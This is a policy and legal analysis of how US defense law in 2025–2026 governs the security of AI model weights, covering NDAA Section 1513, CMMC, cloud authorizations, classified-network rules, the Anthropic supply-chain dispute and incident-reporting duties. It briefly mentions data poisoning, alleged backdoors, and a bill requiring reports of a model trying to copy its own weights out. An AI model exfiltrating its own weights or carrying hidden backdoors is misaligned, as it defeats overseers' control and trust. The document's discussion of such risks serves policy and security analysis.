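CMMC checks how well a company protects the Defense Department's information, so it may not cover the company's model weights. In December 2025, while the department was still introducing CMMC, Congress ordered the department to write security requirements for the AI it acquires. That order, Section 1513 of the defense policy law for fiscal year 2026, specifically mentions model weights.

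AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text of the provision, which became law on December 18, 2025. The provision's requirements all apply to the Secretary of Defense. AI companies take on new duties only when the department turns those requirements into rules or contract terms.

According to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill by 26 votes to 1 on July 9, 2025, five days before the department announced its awards to all four developers. That version already contained a security framework for AI. *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (Friedman, 2025) reported that it also ordered a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC, so the committee was considering the burden of security rules while proposing new ones.

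### What the department has to write

The department must first develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. Congress listed the risks that it has to cover:

- theft or unintended exposure of AI systems or data;
- tampering by adversaries;
- weaknesses in the supply chain, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves;
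- risks from the department's own workforce, including insiders.

Surprisingly, Congress limited the last item to the department's workforce. It doesn't cover a researcher at an AI company who copies the weights for a foreign government, though that researcher is as much an insider as a disloyal official. The department could still deal with company insiders under the heading of theft, since the list is not exhaustive.

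The framework must also cover training, continuous monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents. Security must be proportionate to the national security or foreign policy risks if someone stole or tampered with the system. As far as feasible, the department must draw on existing federal standards and build the framework as an extension of its current programs, including CMMC.

In the second step, the department must amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", to require companies to follow the framework's best practices. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm alert, describes this as an instruction to put the framework into both DFARS and CMMC. But the statute lets the department use another legal instrument and does not require it to extend CMMC where that isn't feasible.

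Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development and deployment. For example, a rule that researchers may open a model's weights only in a guarded room with no outside connection would make theft much harder, but it might also double the time each experiment takes. If the delay lets a rival country catch up through its own research, the United States loses part of the lead the rule was supposed to protect. But if a company works faster with poor security, the rival may be able to steal the results.

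The statute doesn't specify how to strike this balance. The requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology and the task, so a firm that only stores a model could face different rules from the firm that trained it. The department must also compare the options openly. A secretary who cared mostly about speed could still adopt light requirements and say they resulted from the weighing the statute requires.

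### From protecting information to protecting a system

Section 1513 covers any AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and all the components involved in developing and deploying it. These include source code, model weights, the data used to develop the system, details of the methods and algorithms used, and software for evaluating the system's trustworthiness.

The older rules apply to information in which the government has an interest. Section 1513 instead covers the parts of any system the department acquires, regardless of who owns them or whether they contain anything from the government.

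Section 1513 covers the weights of a general-purpose model that the department acquires, along with the training code and notes on how the company trained it, even if the company used its own money and the department never sent it any controlled information. Under the older test, the weights on the company's servers probably wouldn't count as controlled information. Section 1513 applies without anyone having to decide whether the weights have a military application or whether an official should have marked them.

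The list covers nearly everything of value that an AI developer could lose. It leaves out customers' data, chips and data centers, although the required physical security standards would make little sense if they didn't cover the buildings.

Congress expressly listed theft and told the department to consider its consequences for national security and foreign policy generally. A company might still argue that theft matters under the framework only when it endangers the department's own operations, for example because the thief could study the copied weights to find inputs that fool the military's version. The argument would rest on the framework's stated purpose, which is to reduce risks to the department from *using* AI, and on the fact that copying the weights leaves the department's version working as before. It is weak because Congress's instructions extend beyond those operations.

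### Hosted access, other copies and unreleased models

The main uncertainty in the definition is the word "acquired." The department often pays for access to a model that stays on the developer's servers or in a commercial cloud, in which case it may have acquired an AI system or only a service.

A company could argue that it sold only a service. Under the statute, the framework covers AI systems "of the Department of Defense", and a subscriber doesn't normally say that a website it pays to use is its own. If 10,000 ordinary subscriptions were enough, a modest purchase could put a company's most valuable files under defense rules. Congress would probably have said so more plainly if it had wanted that result.

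The case for including hosted access is stronger. Federal purchasing rules have long treated buying services as a form of acquisition, and the section's title refers to "procurement requirements". The definition of a covered entity includes companies that host or store AI. That could mean only cloud companies that run government-owned models, but the list of components suggests a broader meaning. The department rarely receives a commercial developer's training data or the details of its methods, so if the law covered only delivered systems, much of that list would not apply in the commercial market, where the department gets its most capable models.

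The text better supports protecting every copy of the weights that a company holds, not just the one that serves the department. The definition refers to the numerical parameters of the trained system, which are identical in every copy, and protecting one copy would not stop a thief from taking another. A company could answer that narrow tailoring calls for strict security around the defense copy and ordinary security elsewhere, especially if the other copies serve millions of consumers. Even if the rules cover every copy, the department could set different requirements for different copies.

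Unreleased models are mostly outside the definition because the department hasn't acquired them. This is a serious limit if a developer uses its best model only for its own research. There are two partial exceptions. The definition covers methods the company used to train a model for the department, even if it also uses them to train the next one. It also covers training examples that the company generates with an unreleased model to train a smaller model it sells to the department, because they are data used in the smaller model's development. The unreleased model itself might count as an associated component, though this would stretch the meaning of "component", since the model is a complete system with separate uses.

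It is also unclear when coverage ends. The department acquired Anthropic's services under the 2025 award and banned them in March 2026. "Acquired" could include any model the department has ever bought, or only those it still has a right to use.

### Which companies and agreements the rules could reach

A covered entity is one that has "a contract or other agreement" with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI. This includes other transaction agreements like the 2025 awards.

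Even so, amending DFARS alone would not extend the requirements to those agreements, because DFARS does not apply to other transactions. Such an amendment would miss the companies that Congress was most likely to have in mind. The department would have to use its power to take "other similar action", perhaps by ordering its officials to write the requirements into every AI agreement. It would normally need the company's consent to add them to an agreement already signed.

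The definition is weak when a subsidiary signs the agreement, as with OpenAI and Google in 2025. It covers the entity that enters into the agreement, but the parent company may train the model and hold the weights. Section 1513 lacks the DFARS wording that covers systems someone else operates for a contractor. The department could solve this by requiring the subsidiary to get matching commitments from its parent, and it could require them from outside suppliers too. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) expects the requirements to extend deep into the supply chain, even to small companies and those new to defense work.

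Section 1513 creates no duty to report incidents. The framework must include "incident reporting procedures", but Congress didn't specify what counts as an incident, who has to report it or how soon. A later rule could require a company to report a theft of weights within three days, or it could satisfy the text by setting procedures only for the department's own staff. Until a rule exists, a company's duty to tell the department about a theft depends on its agreement and the older definitions.

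### The strictest tier and RAND's five levels

The department must give priority to the most capable AI systems, those likely to interest attackers most. Congress specified that the strictest requirements for these systems must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

Under federal law, a national security system is one that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or other work critical to military and intelligence missions, or that holds classified information. An ordinary payroll system doesn't qualify. Security varies widely within the category, which includes both isolated networks for Top Secret material and unclassified systems that a military mission depends on. The benchmark therefore covers a range of security levels, and the department can choose among them.

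The 2024 RAND study on securing model weights, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, instead defined five security levels by the kind of attack each would probably stop. The five kinds differ in the people, time and money behind them.

| RAND level | Attack it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
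| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

RAND's levels are easier to test than "similar to a national security system," because a company can hire ten experts for several months and see whether they get in. If the department used its most isolated classified networks as the model, it would presumably be aiming for Level 4 or 5. If it chose an unclassified system, the result could be nearer Level 3.

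In 2024 the RAND researchers thought that frontier AI developers could not yet achieve Level 5 and would need help from the national security community to reach it. Commercial models are also harder to isolate than classified networks, which can admit a few thousand vetted users and cut all links to the internet. A company has to connect its model to the public to sell it. Copying the rules for classified networks would therefore protect an archived copy of the weights better than the copies used to answer customers' questions.

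### Why a standard for CUI may not stop a state

Adding a few AI requirements to NIST SP 800-171 would be an obvious, quick and familiar way to implement Section 1513, but it may not protect model weights well enough. NIST designed the standard's 110 requirements for information whose disclosure would do serious harm, one grade below severe or catastrophic harm. The weights of a leading model may belong in the higher grade, and the states that want them can spend far more on stealing them than they would on stealing a typical contractor's drawings.

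Many of the requirements stop common attacks, such as logging in with a stolen password. A state can bypass them by recruiting a researcher who already has permission to open the files, planting a flaw in software the company buys, or using a weakness nobody else has discovered. The standard calls for screening staff and teaching them to recognize insider threats, but a researcher recruited years after the screening would still have a valid account.

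Weights files are also much larger than documents, so limiting how fast data can leave a cluster would slow their theft, but a standard written for documents has no reason to require such a limit. A thief could remove two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. If special hardware limited all outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take 23 days, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. A controlled repair manual of one megabyte would get out within a second either way. The limit suits a cluster that sends out only text. A busy service might need to send more, and the limit would frustrate engineers who move models between data centers.

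Congress allowed for measures like this. The department should, where feasible, design the extra requirements for its software systems generally, but it may include parts specific to highly capable AI. It could start from the extra requirements in the suspended CMMC Level 3, which come from a federal standard for defending against persistent, well-funded attackers.

### One year later

Section 1513 sets no due date for the framework or the rules. Its only deadline was for the department to update the congressional defense committees on its progress within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring pointed to CMMC as a warning, since it began with a provision in the fiscal year 2020 defense policy law and did not take effect until late 2025. At that pace, rules under Section 1513 would arrive around the end of 2031, more than four years after the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are due to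 end.

The law does not require the department to publish the June update, and no copy was public by early December 2026. There was also no public sign of a draft framework or a proposed DFARS rule. The department may have done more in private, because it is supposed to develop the framework with industry and academia.

A neighboring provision sets firmer deadlines. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days and a report on threats and security measures by August 31, 2026. The policy concerns the department's own use of AI, so it doesn't fill the gap for companies, but the work could inform the framework.

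Lawfare describes AI security as one of the safety-related areas where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth included "AI capabilities employed securely" in a definition of responsible AI. This makes outright neglect of AI security less likely, but the phrase could cover only the military's own systems and not a developer's research cluster.

The suspension of CMMC's later phases made Section 1513 harder to implement. In January 2026 Freshfields read the section as an endorsement of CMMC and told companies that the program was unlikely to be abandoned. Six months later the department suspended the program's outside assessments, which would have been the natural way to check compliance with a strict tier for AI. The department hasn't abandoned CMMC, and the suspension does not cancel Section 1513. The department could still issue security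 requirements with self-assessment, or attach them to another of its security programs. But self-assessment is poor evidence that a company could withstand a foreign intelligence service, since the company may never notice a successful attack.

### Bills that would go further

In 2026, without waiting for the framework, several members of Congress proposed measures to cover some of what Section 1513 leaves out, mainly reporting and insider threats.

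Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), addresses weights most clearly. It would require a reporting clause in the department's AI contracts and "other agreement[s]." A company would have 72 hours after discovery to report the theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, or a model's attempt to copy its own weights out. The duty would cover any model the company develops, trains, hosts or provides, including unreleased models and those the department has never bought.

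The department would have to add the clause to existing agreements within 90 days. The bill would therefore apply to deals like the 2025 awards, although a company might argue that the government can't change a signed agreement on its own.

Gillibrand's bill would give a company 72 hours to report credible evidence of a serious vulnerability related to weight theft, but seven days to report a serious vulnerability that could permit someone to extract a model. The same flaw could easily fit both descriptions. The clause would also apply only to companies whose models the Secretary designates as frontier models, so it would bind no company if the Secretary designated none.

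In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to tell the department who has access to their model weights, certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours. The original 2025 awards might not qualify if the final wording counted the money the department has committed instead of an award's ceiling.

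In June, Representative Jackson of Texas proposed a softer approach in an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would have the department issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on vetting staff, limiting access and detecting spies.

A House subcommittee's draft for the same bill, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a program for reporting AI incidents. It defines an incident by what an AI system does, such as causing unintended harm or operating outside approved limits. Copying a weights file while the system runs normally doesn't fit that definition. The weakness that allowed the theft might qualify as a reportable vulnerability if it could also compromise the system's integrity. This draft also has a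 Section 1513, but that section is about autonomous weapons.

Other proposals would help companies defend themselves. A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young would direct the National Security Agency to write a security playbook for advanced AI. SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* lists model-weight theft among the risks the playbook should address. According to MeriTalk, the agency would work with AI developers and produce an unclassified version for industry. The playbook would offer the kind of government expertise that the RAND researchers thought the highest security level would need, but only as advice. In July, Banks and Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill to let AI companies cooperate against espionage. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill as a response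 to model theft and other Chinese efforts to copy American AI.

The annual defense bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law, because Congress passes one every year. On July 14, 2026, the Senate failed to open debate on its version for fiscal year 2027; the vote was 50 to 46, and it needed 60 in favor (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Congress was still working on the final text in early December.

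## Government clouds and classified networks in 2026

While Congress considered new security rules for AI, the Defense Department moved the developers' models from prototypes into everyday use. Its staff reach many of these models through government clouds, which are data centers that a cloud company reserves for public agencies. When a model runs on another company's government cloud, that company holds the department's data and must usually meet the security requirements that come with it. The developer may hold none of the data, but it still has the model's original weights on its own systems.

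### From prototypes to everyday use

In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, an online portal to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. The department intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 1.3 million people in the department had used it by May 2026.

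Anthropic's competitors next reached agreements for classified networks. OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, 2026. On May 1 the department announced agreements covering classified systems with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, the startup Reflection AI and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier that year. Amazon and Microsoft are better known in government for running clouds than for training models.

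SiliconANGLE calls the May agreements procurement contracts. If they are, the standard DFARS security clauses would normally apply, which would be a large change from the 2025 agreements. But news reports often use "contract" for any kind of deal, and Google described its classified deal as an amendment to its existing agreement.

On August 31 ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. The department expects staff to use its version of ChatGPT for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. This work involves a lot of documents, and users can upload files, so some will upload CUI. The portal's limits reduce how much CUI arrives automatically. In September an official complained that the portal had no programming interface and couldn't connect to an email inbox, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

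### What a cloud authorization covers

A commercial cloud service normally needs an authorization under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before a federal agency puts its data there. FedRAMP has three sets of requirements, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach could do. An independent assessor tests the service, and other agencies can then reuse the result.

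The Defense Department adds requirements of its own and grades cloud services by Impact Level:

- Level 2 is for public information and other information that needs little protection.
- Level 4 is for CUI.
- Level 5 is for more sensitive CUI and for unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret.

The May agreements also mention Level 7. The department's cloud security guide has traditionally stopped at Level 6, so Level 7 probably means networks for more highly classified information.

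All three companies' models on GenAI.mil run at Level 5. A Level 5 service must be physically separate from the cloud provider's nongovernment customers, so a model copy there is better isolated than the copy that serves the public.

An authorization covers a particular service, not the company behind it. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude, Anthropic's model, at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government thereby accepted the security of the cloud service through which its staff used Claude, but the authorization provides no evidence about the security of the cluster on which Anthropic trains its next model.

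The July 2026 suspension of CMMC's outside assessments did not affect FedRAMP. An independent assessor may therefore check the servers holding the government's copy of the weights, while no outside assessor has to check the developer's servers holding the original.

### Who reports a break-in at the host

A separate DFARS clause, 252.239-7010, covers companies that sell cloud services to the department. They must report all cyber incidents related to the service and, like other contractors that report incidents, must preserve evidence and allow forensic access. They may not use the government's data for their own purposes.

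This clause also covers incidents that don't involve covered defense information. If an intruder copied only a model's weights from the department's cloud service, the host would probably have to report it, because harm to any information on the system counts as a cyber incident. If the weights were stolen from the developer's own training cluster instead, the developer might not have to report the theft to the department.

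FedRAMP also requires cloud providers to notify affected agencies within one hour of identifying an incident that threatens federal data, while defense contractors have 72 hours to report an incident.

Whether the developer must also report the break-in depends largely on who hired whom. Suppose the department buys a cloud service from Amazon, and Amazon offers a developer's model through it. Amazon holds the department's prompts and files, so Amazon reports the break-in. The developer might not learn that someone stole its weights unless its contract with Amazon requires Amazon to tell it.

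When a developer sells its model directly to the department and runs it on servers rented from Amazon, Amazon operates those servers for the developer. If the servers hold covered defense information, they therefore count as the developer's covered system, and the developer must report an incident on them. A developer that accepted the DFARS safeguarding clause must also ensure that its host meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate and follows the same steps for reporting and preserving evidence.

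Under the second arrangement, Amazon's security staff may find an intruder on Monday and not tell the developer until Thursday. The rules don't specify whether the developer's 72-hour deadline runs from Monday or Thursday, so its contract should require the host to notify it within hours.

Large cloud companies are more likely than AI developers to have accepted these two DFARS clauses, because they also sell to the department under ordinary procurement contracts. One of these is the department's main cloud contract, which it signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022.

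Even with a host that meets every requirement, the developer has several things left to secure:

- the original weights, the training code and the systems on which it builds new models;
- the weights file it delivers, which someone could alter before it reaches the host;
- the accounts of any employees who can log in to the government cloud;
- logs, error reports and failed prompts that come back from government users and can turn the developer's own network into a covered system.

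### How the four developers' models reach the department

The four developers' arrangements differ most in what each developer can still do once its model is running. Much of this is public for Anthropic and OpenAI, but little is for Google and xAI.

| Developer | Unclassified use | Classified use | Developer's role after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Authorized at Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025; never joined GenAI.mil | Through partners such as Palantir, until the department's move to other models | Cannot see prompts or change the running model |
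| Google | On GenAI.mil since December 2025, at Level 5 | Under a 2026 agreement | Sells the unclassified service through its own cloud business; classified role not public |
| OpenAI | On GenAI.mil since August 2026, at Level 5 | Under the February 2026 agreement, by cloud only | Runs and updates its own safety software; has cleared engineers on the work |
| xAI | On GenAI.mil since August 2026, at Level 5 | Under SpaceX's 2026 agreement | Not public |

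Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a defense software company, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, which reproduces a March 2026 court decision. Anthropic later made Claude Gov, a separate version for national security users. Anthropic supplied the model, and the cloud companies and the department tested it before use. The running model didn't learn from its users, and the only way to change it was to replace it with a newly trained one. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

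This arrangement keeps the department's data away from Anthropic, so Anthropic's employees can't leak it. But Anthropic couldn't tell if someone copied the weights from a partner's network, so it had to rely on the partner.

OpenAI chose to stay more involved. It says it runs the safety software around its models in the classified cloud, including programs called classifiers that flag certain kinds of requests. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help with this work. OpenAI wants this access to check that the department respects the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The access could also help OpenAI notice an intruder, but each employee account and software update gives intruders another way in.

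OpenAI also refused to put its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those on drones, citing concerns about autonomous weapons. Keeping the models off these devices also helps protect their weights, since an enemy could otherwise recover them from a crashed aircraft.

OpenAI says its services under the February agreement are not for the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and that those agencies would need a new agreement. That agreement could have different security terms.

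Google is the simplest case for unclassified work because the AI developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group. Google doesn't have to rely on a competitor to tell it about a theft, but the same group has to notice, investigate and report its own failures.

### What classified work adds

In addition to using a secure cloud, a company that handles classified information must follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program, which are in 32 CFR part 117. The rules apply to any agreement that requires a company to have access to classified information, including an other transaction.

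The company first needs a facility clearance, which covers the company itself and not just a building. A government office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company, which must get personal clearances for its senior managers and appoint officials to run its security and insider threat programs. The agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

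Each employee who handles classified information also needs a clearance and a reason to see it. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify. This excludes many researchers at AI companies, including some who know the model best.

The agency also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, which means looking at whether foreign shareholders, lenders, directors or customers could influence the company in a way that puts classified information at risk. The company must report relevant changes, so a large investment from a foreign government's fund could lead to a new review. If the risk is small, a board resolution may be enough. In more serious cases, government-approved US citizens may have to exercise the foreign owner's voting rights.

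These checks don't necessarily cover the company that trains the models. When a subsidiary does the classified work, its parent must normally either hold a clearance at the same level or formally exclude itself from access to the classified information. OpenAI and Google signed their 2025 agreements through subsidiaries, but neither company's clearance arrangement is public. If either parent has excluded itself, most of the duties that come with a clearance apply only to the subsidiary, while the parent keeps the original weights.

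A cleared company must report the loss or suspected compromise of classified information, cyber incidents on its classified systems, and suspicious contacts, such as a foreign intelligence officer approaching a cleared employee.

Section 393 of title 10 of the US Code also requires a cleared contractor to report each successful penetration of an unclassified network that holds information created by or for the department, if the department requires enhanced protection for that information. This is narrower than the duty described earlier for unclassified systems, which also covers incidents that may have done harm. Section 393 doesn't apply if an intruder enters a training cluster that has never held defense information, even if the company has a Top Secret clearance.

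Part 117 has one duty that could apply to the theft of ordinary commercial weights. A cleared company must promptly report to the FBI any actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations. If an engineer with no clearance tried to copy a commercial model's weights for a foreign intelligence service at one of those locations, the company might have to report it as espionage, even though the weights are private and unclassified.

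"Espionage" in these rules could mean only spying on government secrets, since the program exists to protect classified information. But other parts of the same rules expressly limit duties to classified information or classified systems, and this reporting duty has no such limit, so reporting is probably the safer course for the company. The duty may still not cover theft by an ordinary criminal who wants to sell the weights, and a company may not know at first who the thief is.

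### Whether weights on a classified network become classified

When a company copies a model to a Secret network, people must handle that copy like other material on the network. They can't take it back to the office on a portable drive without a review. But this handling rule doesn't settle whether the model's weights are classified information.

Under the 2009 presidential order on classification, an official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. The official must also be able to identify the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. That damage might be easy to identify for a leading model, but the first condition is a problem when a company trained the model with its own money for customers in general.

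A government lawyer could say that the department controls the copy on its own network. But while a document's CUI status can depend on who holds it, classification applies to information wherever it is. If the numbers in the department's copy were classified, the identical numbers on the company's commercial servers would be too, and the company would have to stop its uncleared engineers from working on its own public service. It is hard to believe that anyone intends this result, and the first condition in the order seems designed to prevent it.

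However, if someone fine-tunes the copy on classified reports, the new weights may reveal the reports' contents, as with CUI. People would then have to treat those weights as classified and keep them on the classified network. The company's original would keep its earlier status because it contains nothing from the reports.

The case is harder when a cleared engineer sees that the model misreads a particular kind of satellite image and wants to fix this in the next commercial version. The weakness may be classified, because an adversary could exploit it. If it is, the engineer can't describe it to uncleared colleagues or build a training set around it. The company could probably find and fix a more general fault, such as losing track of very long documents, by using public documents.

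Like an enclave, then, a Secret network protects only the copy of a general-purpose model that is on it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the department

Most of the duties in this section depend on a business relationship, and Anthropic's ended in 2026. The dispute began in the fall of 2025, during negotiations over adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

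Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department argued that it, not a supplier, should decide how to use lawful tools in war, and it feared that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two couldn't agree.

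On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

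Model weights were part of the department's case. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behavior during combat, and warned of hidden biases and backdoors. The concern was the integrity of the weights, meaning whether the department could trust the model it was running, rather than their theft by a foreign government.

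On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the first designation. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin held that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. The department remained free to choose another supplier under the ruling.

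By then the department had nearly done so. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on the Maven system had moved months earlier. The remaining 10% was more than a week past the original 180-day deadline, which suggests that removing a model from classified systems is slow even under orders. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

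On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation 2-1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Under that reading, a supplier could pose a supply chain risk without hostile intent. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever.

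In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the ruling lets the department use the statute as a threat in contract negotiations.

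The dissent is more convincing about the purpose of the law, which Congress described with words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously." The majority has a point about the practical risk, since a military planner needs to know whether a model will work, not only why it might fail. But a department with that worry doesn't need to label the supplier a security risk, because it can buy a different model, as the Pentagon did here.

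The broad reading could also affect how developers protect their weights. Because the law covers manipulation by "any person," the department could now more easily exclude a developer whose security is so poor that a spy could alter a model before delivery. That part of the definition wouldn't cover theft, since a spy who only copies the weights doesn't change how the department's version works.

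Both rulings stood in late 2026. The August ruling remained in effect, and the September ruling left the second designation in place, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had overturned panel decisions that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

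The Pentagon may not have broken with Anthropic completely. SiliconANGLE mentions reports that the department was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April, despite the ban. Any such use would have its own terms, which are not public.

The department called Anthropic a national security risk, then canceled the agreements through which it could have set security terms for the company. Anthropic still had the weights of models that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities," and foreign governments had as much reason to steal them as before.

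### Duties that outlast an agreement

Some security duties continue after an agreement ends, usually because the company still has something that belongs to the government or did something while the agreement was in force:

- **Classified information.** A company must protect any classified material it still has. Part 117 normally allows it to keep material from a finished contract for two years unless the department objects. Employees' personal secrecy agreements have no end date.
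- **The clearance itself.** A facility clearance doesn't end automatically with one agreement. While a company has it, the duty to report possible espionage to the FBI continues. The government can end the clearance once the company has no further need for it. Whether Anthropic still has its clearance is not public.
- **Leftover CUI.** Defense data on a company's server remains CUI after the work stops. The agreement should tell the company to return or destroy it. If an intruder takes it first, the company probably still has to report, because the reporting regulation defines a contractor as someone who "has accepted" an agreement. A company could argue that this means a current one.
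- **Evidence of an incident.** If a company reports a break-in a week before its agreement ends, it still has to keep the system images for the full 90 days.
- **False statements.** The government generally has six years, and at most ten, to sue over a false claim about security.

Export controls and other general laws also continue, since they never depended on the agreement.

The safeguarding duty is easier to end, because a company can remove the defense information from a system and stop following the DFARS clause there. Any weights on that system then lose the clause's protection. A term that specifically protected weights would also normally end with the agreement, unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

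The developer's weights may also remain on the department's networks for a while. During the 180-day removal period, copies of Claude were still running on networks that Anthropic couldn't enter, so it could not delete them or check that anyone else had. A developer that wants proof of deletion has to ask for it in the agreement, before a dispute begins.

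## What a theft of model weights would trigger at the end of 2026

A developer can keep copies of the same model's weights on its training cluster, on a server it uses for defense work and on a classified network. If a spy steals one, whom the developer must tell depends mostly on which copy the spy took, even though each contains the same model.

### One theft from three places

Suppose a developer trained a model with its own money for customers in general. The developer has a facility clearance and an other transaction agreement with the Defense Department that includes the standard reporting terms. At 9 a.m. on Monday, December 14, 2026, its security team discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights.

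In the first version, the spies took the weights from the main training cluster, which has never held defense data. The developer doesn't have to tell the Defense Department, because the cluster is not a covered system and the theft doesn't interrupt any support the armed forces depend on. Because the developer has a clearance, it probably must report possible espionage to the FBI, but it wouldn't have to without one. It may still tell the department voluntarily, which the Code of Federal Regulations encourages.

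The developer can't be sure this version applies until it has checked its other systems, since the spies may have used the same stolen accounts to reach a server with defense data. If it investigates only the training cluster, it may not find out that it has something to report.

In the second version, the weights were on an unclassified server that also holds the department's marked maintenance questions. Because the incident affected a covered system, the developer must report it to the department by 9 a.m. on Thursday, December 17, even if the spies took only the weights and never opened the questions. If it files on the last day, it must keep images of the server until March 17, 2027. The department would probably learn about the weights from the report or those images. But the regulation requires a search for compromised defense information, so the developer might say little about its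 own losses.

In the third version, the spies copied the weights from a Secret network. If a cleared contractor, either the developer or a cloud company, operates the network, it must report the incident to the department immediately under the rules of the National Industrial Security Program. It must also report any loss of classified information, such as military users' prompts. If the department operates the network itself, the developer may have nothing to report, because it can't see inside the network. The developer might learn of the theft only if its agreement requires the department to tell it.

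| Where the spies copied the weights | Who must hear about it | By when | Rule | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial training cluster with no defense data | The FBI, probably, if the developer has a clearance | Promptly | 32 CFR part 117 | Telling the Defense Department or other developers |
| Unclassified system that also holds covered defense information | The Defense Department | Within 72 hours of discovery | 32 CFR 236.4, through the agreement | Telling other developers |
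| | The FBI, probably, if the developer has a clearance | Promptly | 32 CFR part 117 | |
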